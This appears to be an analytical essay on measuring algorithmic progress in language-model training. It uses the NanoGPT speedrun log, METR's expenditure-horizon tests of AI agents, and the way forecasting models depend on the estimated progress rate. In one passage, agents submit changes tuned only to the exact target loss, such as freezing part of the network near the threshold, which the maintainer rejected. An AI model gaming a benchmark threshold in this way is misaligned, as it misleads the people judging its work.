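The most useful log for language models comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record is the shortest time taken to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text. Contestants may change the network's design, the optimiser and the code that runs on the chips.

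*Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Machines differ slightly in speed, so contestants rerun the previous record on their own hardware, and the maintainer subtracts the improvement they measure from the official time. For example, when the official record was 86.10 seconds, one contestant's rerun took 86.74 seconds and their new code took 86.22. The improvement was 0.52 seconds, so the new official time was 85.58 seconds.

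A 31-fold gain in 22 months is 6.5× a year, but this isn't the rate of algorithmic progress. Contestants started from a recipe close to that of GPT-2 and spent the first months adding techniques that other people had already published. The log dates a technique by when it entered the contest, which can be years after its discovery. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets 1.6× a year. Nearly all of the time saved within the contest came from using fewer operations, with faster execution adding only about 1.1×, so training time is a decent proxy for training compute here. (AI models estimated the operation counts.)

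Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2. The figure appears to be Whitfill's estimate, which METR's note describes as the fall in training *time* on fixed hardware, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and faster code. For operations alone, Whitfill also gets a fall of 1.6–1.7× a year, or roughly 27- to 41-fold over seven years.

The log is better for finding changes of pace. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the 53 records that then cut it from 173.8 seconds to 85.6 by March 2026, a pace of about 2.9× a year. Averaging over the whole period since January 2025 gives 1.9× a year and hides both the pause and the recovery.

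Frequent small improvements make such changes fairly easy to detect. At the later pace, three months should produce about 20 records and cut the time by 23%. If records arrive independently and vary in size as those 53 did, random variation would shift that figure by about 6 percentage points. If the pace doubled, the time would fall by 41%, and a test at the 5% level would detect the change almost nine times in ten. With six models' capability scores over three months, the probability of detection was only about one in four.

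That calculation is optimistic, because contestants inspire each other and one big idea can contribute more than dozens of small ones. In October 2026 Brunborg reported cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, equal to 20 months of progress at the earlier pace. He used idle processors to count which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text, and gave the model the most common continuations as hints. The model trains on only part of this text, so some of the gain comes from looking text up instead of learning it. I doubt that a developer who already trains on trillions of tokens would save nearly as much.

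One informal structural-break test, summarised by Google's Gemini model, found the strongest break at record 12, in November 2024, when contestants adopted a more flexible way of computing attention. The slope on logarithmic axes fell from 0.80 to 0.53 after the break. But the test plotted each record's time against its number instead of its date, so it suggests that later records each gained less but can't show whether progress in the contest slowed over time.

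### Where the ideas came from

METR's April note also classified the records, with help from Claude Code. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7× speed-up, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0×, and inventions gave 1.6×. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The early records therefore mostly show how fast people adopted known methods, while the later ones come closer to tracking research.

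One early invention from the speedrun was the Muon optimiser, later used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements in his nanochat model also started in the speedrun. Some of the speedrun's ideas therefore transfer to other models, although gains from small models often shrink in larger ones.

When METR wrote its note, the official history listed four records credited to AI agents, each shared with a human. On Brunborg's list, these records cut the time by between 0.5% and 1.3% each, or 3.8% in total. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but many recent human records were no deeper, so four cases aren't enough to show a difference between agents and humans. One agent did find that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which humans had missed for months. Nobody has published how many attempts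 failed before these four succeeded, what they cost or how closely people directed them.

### Putting a price on one per cent

In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that accounts for cost, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent working alone would achieve the same improvement as human researchers. Smaller budgets would yield more improvement if spent on the agent, and larger ones if spent on researchers.

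To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two prolific contestants. They had spent about 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up to match the interviews, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounds the cost of each 1% to $2,500.

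The true figure is probably higher. One contestant reported another 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year, which METR left out of the calculation. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the six records took directly. The figure also excludes time spent by people who tried but never set a record, and by the researchers whose papers inspired some of the entries.

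Surprisingly, the estimated hours of work needed for a 1% gain hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation for research, this implies a $\beta$ close to zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The estimates are also unreliable for individual records. For one record, the AI model estimated 7 hours, but the contestant remembered spending 40.

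METR then gave six AI models up to 10,000 dollars each to improve on record 78, from March 2026. The budget covered the cost of running the model and the chips for its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only improvements that disappeared on retesting, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between 600 and 3,300 dollars. Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Since mid-2025, the contest's record had improved by 1.5% about every five days on average.

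The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. He called most of them "fiddling with knobs", though he liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. He rejected tricks that worked only for this exact target loss, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within 0.001 of the target.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
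|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars | 120 dollars | 160 dollars |
| 2,500 dollars | 3,300 dollars | 2,300 dollars |
| 10,000 dollars | 14,400 dollars | 9,400 dollars |

Since the horizons depend heavily on an uncertain human cost, I put more weight on the percentage gains. They suggest that these agents, working alone, added little to the contest. METR didn't measure people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI.

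Starting from a recent record was important because models may already know the improvements that followed an older one. When METR started agents from a record set in November 2024, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and did so. The same problem affects *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which asks agents to reproduce 19 past records, because newer models are more likely to have seen the solutions.

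Newer agents also do better. On a separate track of the speedrun, contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 runs by Claude and Codex agents on this track. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. The agents mainly tuned and combined published ideas, and when they had to propose something new, they found no improvement.

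Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models on the same track. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Judging from the published percentages, the human record was about 2,600 steps by then. METR's July results probably understate what the best agents can now do, but people trying to beat the published record had also moved ahead again.

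### Discovery rates around January 2026

METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (Cunningham and Rush, August 2026) looked at public logs from several fields. It compared the slopes before and after January 2026, chosen as a date when AI's effects might start to show, but did not formally test for a break. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

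| Field | Example | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL: 6 in 2025, 39 by early August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
| Mathematics | Combinatorics papers: 377 in January 2026, 743 in July | Some acceleration, hard to measure |
| Code and algorithms | Stockfish: about 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No clear acceleration |

The rise in vulnerabilities is too large to be chance, but the count may have risen because people searched harder. The security firm VulnCheck found that reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Exploitation can come months or years after a report, so the gap may shrink.

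For mathematics, as well as counting papers, METR checked well-known lists of open problems and found three problems that people had solved with AI in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on several of the lists, was solved later, in November. These are major results, but problems on such lists are solved too rarely to give a monthly rate.

METR examined seven series of optimisations, and some could hardly have shown an acceleration by August. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, publishes one speed comparison a year and had not yet published its 2026 figure. Nobody had improved on the leading entry in a text-compression contest since October 2023. The chess engine Stockfish is more informative, because testers measure every development version, and it showed no acceleration. The NanoGPT record had started falling regularly in September 2025, before METR's candidate date, and METR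 thinks unacknowledged use of AI could have contributed.

Two of the seven series then jumped, one with Brunborg's result and the other with a new result on the exponent of matrix multiplication. This exponent describes how the work needed to multiply large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known exponent by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it to 2.25, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. That reduction is about 50 times the previous six combined. Neither jump shows that the steady pace has increased, but METR's August finding is now out of date for both series.

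Public logs also leave out most of what laboratories discover. Companies have good reasons to keep such gains secret. In remarks that Willison quotes, Anthropic calls its compute multipliers a competitive advantage that is "hard to replicate". Google DeepMind did announce that its AlphaEvolve system had made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. Outside contestants may also get less from AI than Anthropic's own researchers do, because the company has limited how much Fable 5 helps with developing frontier models.

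### Using a log alongside an aggregate estimate

A log like the speedrun's can help explain a change in the trend of an aggregate series. Suppose a capability index starts rising faster in the spring. If the speedrun and similar logs also show faster improvement at about that time, better algorithms become a more likely cause than extra compute or heavier tuning to benchmarks. If they don't, that is only weak evidence against faster algorithmic progress, because a laboratory may have made the improvement without publishing it.

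The speedrun doesn't measure the overall rate of progress. Its rules fix the training text and it stops before post-training, so it excludes two of the main suspected sources of recent gains. Its pace also depends on who takes part. METR counted 38 contestants by April 2026, and ten of them produced 90% of the total speed-up, so the log could show a slowdown just because two or three of those ten stopped taking part.

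A laboratory could keep a much better log that records, for each improvement, when researchers first measured the gain, how large the gain was at two or three fixed scales, and when a production model first used the improvement. Recording failed experiments and their cost would show whether researchers were getting better at finding improvements or just trying more ideas. With such a log, OpenAI could check whether its loss fell so fast in 2026 because research had sped up or because of the backlog that gw describes.

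## Using the estimates in forecasts

Forecasters mainly use algorithmic progress to estimate when developers will have enough effective compute to reach some milestone. If the milestone needs $M$ times today's effective compute, and each year training compute grows by a factor of $c$ and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of $a$, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{\ln M}{\ln c + \ln a}.$$

Suppose $M$ is 1,000 and compute grows 4× a year. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress, which puts the milestone 1.9 years away. At the ends of his 80% interval, 2× and 50× a year, the milestone is 3.3 and 1.3 years away. The wait varies only 2.5-fold across this 25-fold range of rates because the formula uses logarithms and compute grows equally fast in all three cases.

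For a more distant milestone that needs a million times today's effective compute, the wait is 2.6 to 6.6 years. $M$ is usually a guess too. If algorithmic progress is 10× a year, raising $M$ from a thousand to a million doubles the wait from 1.9 years to 3.7.

### If algorithmic progress depends on compute

The formula assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute growth slowed. They might improve more slowly. Some inventions save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress comes from scaling up. Researchers also need compute for experiments.

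The table shows how long it would take to reach a 1,000-fold milestone if compute growth dropped from 4× to 1.5× a year. In the last column, the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic progress falls in proportion to that of compute.

| Algorithmic progress before the slowdown | Compute still grows 4× a year | Compute slows, algorithms don't | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 11.4 years |
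| 10× | 1.9 years | 2.6 years | 6.4 years |
| 50× | 1.3 years | 1.6 years | 4.5 years |

At 10× a year, the assumption about how much progress depends on compute changes the wait by nearly four years, more than the whole range in the first column. Faster measured progress also doesn't necessarily mean a shorter wait after a slowdown. A forecaster who assumes 10× a year and full dependence on compute expects about the same wait as one who assumes 2× and no dependence.

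*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. Under this assumption, if experimental compute grows at the same rate as training compute, halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizons.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of in 2029 as a simple extrapolation predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

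As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though the trends flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. The comparison supports their assumption about how capability responds to training compute, but it doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments. Steady growth in research staff could have produced the same historical trends. Whitfill and colleagues show in an appendix that if labour also matters, the full slowdown occurs only if labour growth slows too. Their assumptions also rule out a software intelligence explosion.

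### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known forecast to go wrong because of its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to find when effective compute would reach that level. Her median date was around 2050.

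Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the main mistake in Cotra's forecast was the projected rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed about 1.3× a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3×. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7× a year for image classifiers. She chose a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative AI that nobody had yet built. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

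Alexander attributes the gap between 1.3× and 3× to Cotra's source, because matching an old image classifier was an easy target. On a logarithmic scale, the source accounts for about two-thirds of the gap, and Cotra's own adjustment accounts for the other third.

John Crox reviewed these assumptions in 2025 using Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7× a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6×. He put the new figures into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which also includes AI's contribution to research. The model's forecast date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work, moved from 2043 to 2030.

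Crox also changed the compute figures, but the algorithmic rate probably matters most. Alexander describes the distance to AGI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years to cover at a constant 3.6× a year. Correcting only the algorithmic rate reduces this to 13 years, and correcting everything reduces it to 12.

The model isn't tested by whether its corrected date matches what forecasters now expect. The 3× figure is uncertain, and at 10× the same distance would take less than eight years. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the compute needed for AGI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests that a better estimate of algorithmic progress might not have changed the forecast, because Cotra might have adjusted other inputs to keep a date that sounded reasonable. Nobody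 can check what she would have done, but forecasters can reduce this risk by committing to their inputs before they see the resulting date.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the more practical criticism that the model used single values for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of probability distributions. This made the model overconfident. According to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as today's median forecast.

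### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's measurements of time horizons instead of comparisons with the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can take over all the coding work at a leading AI company. The forecasters guess what time horizon this would require and use the historical trend to convert that horizon into effective compute. They then allow for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that successive doublings of the horizon get easier.

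An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress partly cancels out in this method. If algorithms have improved faster than forecasters think, effective compute has also grown faster, but each past doubling of the horizon took more of it, so the milestone requires more too. The rate matters more if compute growth slows. When compute grows 4× a year, algorithms provide 44% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute if they improve 3× a year and 62% if they improve 10×. At the 10× rate, a larger share of progress would therefore continue if compute growth slowed, provided algorithmic progress didn't depend on compute.

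The forecast is more sensitive to the horizon trend. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reported that replacing his accelerating trend with a plain exponential moved his Automated Coder date five years later, to 2034. If he also assumed that the recent doubling time of about four months would continue, the date was 2030, four years earlier.

The structure of the model can matter as much as the data. The December version predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, mostly because it represented AI's help with research differently. The earlier model had mistakenly assumed that further efficiency gains did not get harder to find. New evidence about AI progress had a smaller effect on the forecast.

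Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The new doubling times explain only part of these shifts. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. On an exponential trend with four-month doublings, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

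In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways of setting the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that it was 2×, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20×. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The same calculation gives 13 months if uplift was already 4×, and nearly four years if it was 1.04×, which he considered roughly a lower bound.

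The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. However, the agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs to all three. They acknowledge they might have leaned towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from a simple version of the uplift model before he set his inputs. The uplift trend also relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff. Using several measures still protects the forecast against a fault in any one of them.

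The update also changed how the model handles effective compute. The forecasters now display the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, because defining effective compute requires choosing a measure of equal capability. They also simulate the training run needed to use a software improvement, which makes very fast acceleration less likely in the model.

### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa thought that the AI Futures model, with 33 parameters, was too complex and too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his alternative, which has eight parameters. In this model, efficiency improves according to Jones's equation for research, and the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. Humans work only on the remaining tasks. Kwa chose some conservative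 assumptions, including that AI never automates quite all of the work.

The forecast starts from an assumed efficiency improvement of 5× a year in January 2026, an educated guess based on other forecasting models and conversations with people in the field. It has compute growing 2.6× a year until 2029 and then more slowly. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

METR gives ranges for five other inputs but only a single value for the 5× rate. A rough calculation shows how much that rate could matter. At the midpoints of the published ranges, AI starts by automating 37.5% of tasks, and reaching 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. If compute and efficiency grow at constant rates, the waits from January 2026 are:

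| Efficiency growth per year | Years to 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 2× | 8.8 |
| 5× | 5.7 |
| 10× | 4.5 |
| 50× | 3.0 |

Kwa's full model also includes the slowdown in compute and the effects of automation on research, so its dates would differ. Even so, the nearly six-year range suggests that the rate of progress should have its own distribution. Kwa names two key uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress and how automation depends on effective compute.

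In his published sensitivity analysis, the results depend most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more work. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems too strong, because combining 2× a year with the slowest automation in his range gives a date around 2039 in the rough calculation. Automation would speed up research and bring that date forward, but slower compute growth would push it back.

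Kwa also assumes that training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate, although evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other. He doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI did little of the research before 2025.

### Asking forecasters about a threefold acceleration

For METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting. The two organizations asked how likely effective compute was to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

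The median answers were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to speed up, and that an acceleration would most likely come from improvements in post-training. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%. Small differences mean little with so few participants, and individual answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

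Deciding whether the acceleration had happened would require a difficult comparison. METR defined the growth between two models as the extra compute developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. Nobody is likely to run that experiment at full scale, and the two models might be so far apart in capability that no benchmark could measure both. METR therefore imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value.

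The historical baseline is uncertain too. If compute grew 5× a year from 2018 to 2024 and algorithms improved 3× a year, effective compute grew about 11 million-fold. To match that growth in two years, with compute still growing 5× a year, algorithms would have to improve 675× a year. That figure would be 200× if the historical rate of algorithmic progress was 2× a year, and 25,000× if it was 10×. Two judges who agree about recent progress could therefore disagree about whether it was three times as fast as before.

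Some participants seem to have understood the question differently than METR intended, even though it was carefully worded. A question about a published index would be easier to settle, but further from what METR wanted to know.

### A few months of unusual data

A forecaster who sees several months of fast progress can mistake a burst for a lasting trend, or wait for certainty while the effects of a real change compound. How much each error matters depends on how long the change lasts. Suppose compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic progress rises from 3× to 9× a year, either for six months or permanently.

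| What happens | Wait for a 1,000-fold milestone | Wait for a million-fold milestone |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| Six-month burst | 2.6 years | 5.3 years |
| Lasting change | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |

The burst brings the 1,000-fold and million-fold milestones forward by less than three months each. A forecaster who mistakes it for a permanent change would expect the million-fold milestone almost a year and a half too early. But if the change is permanent and the forecaster ignores it for a year, they will think the 1,000-fold milestone is 21 months away when it is 11 months away.

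The main argument for caution in late 2025 was that the recent acceleration was plausibly due to a temporary cause, the rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others said early that year that they couldn't sustain that rate of scaling for more than one or two years. For this reason, Kokotajlo thought in December that a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

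Forecasters had also been revising their timelines in both directions. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) considered full automation of AI research before 2028 less likely than before, partly because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. A few months later, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier. In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster revised his account of his own views and said they "aren't that stable on reflection".

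However, by the spring of 2026, new models had continued the fast trend rather than slowing as Kokotajlo expected. He and Lifland also had more than three months of evidence, since METR's revised tasks had changed the estimates for older models. METR later found that Anthropic's capability scores had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that Kokotajlo and Lifland were right to react, although the cause may be temporary.

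Weak evidence usually justifies only a partial update. With three months of capability scores, a test can detect a doubling of the pace of progress roughly one time in four, with a false alarm roughly one time in twenty. A forecaster who initially gives a lasting change a 10% chance should raise this to about 36% after a positive result. A negative result should lower it only to 8%, because the test would probably miss a real change. A positive result deserves less weight if the forecaster noticed the fast months before choosing the test.

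### Working rules

Forecasters should run the whole model with a range of estimates for algorithmic progress and publish the resulting range of dates. A central estimate of 10× a year is of little use without the dates for 2× and 50×. More data won't necessarily narrow the range of dates. The AI Futures Project said that another year of evidence should, on average, make its forecast more certain, but that uncertainty could easily grow if progress looked slower, because the likely dates would then spread over more years.

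Forecasters also benefit from using at least two trends, one from the long historical record and one from recent data, and shifting weight between them as evidence arrives. Kokotajlo's exponential dates of 2034 and 2030 are more informative than their average of 2032. Each trend needs an assumption about what happens if compute growth slows.

Forecasters should define in advance what would count as a break in the trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that AI revenue growing fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less to later ones. A similar rule for capabilities would specify the index, the baseline period, the size of the change and the number of new models required. A 50% rise in pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about a year to detect, so forecasters who declared a break of that size after three months would mostly be responding to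 noise. They should also define what would count as a return to the old trend.

Finally, forecasters should distinguish catch-up rates from frontier rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a median catch-up rate of 16× a year. A developer could match an existing model with a thousandth of the original training budget after about 2.5 years at that rate, or 1.7 years at 60×. If compute grows 4× a year, mistakenly using 60× in a frontier forecast would put a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute 1.3 years away, compared with 2.8 years at 3×.
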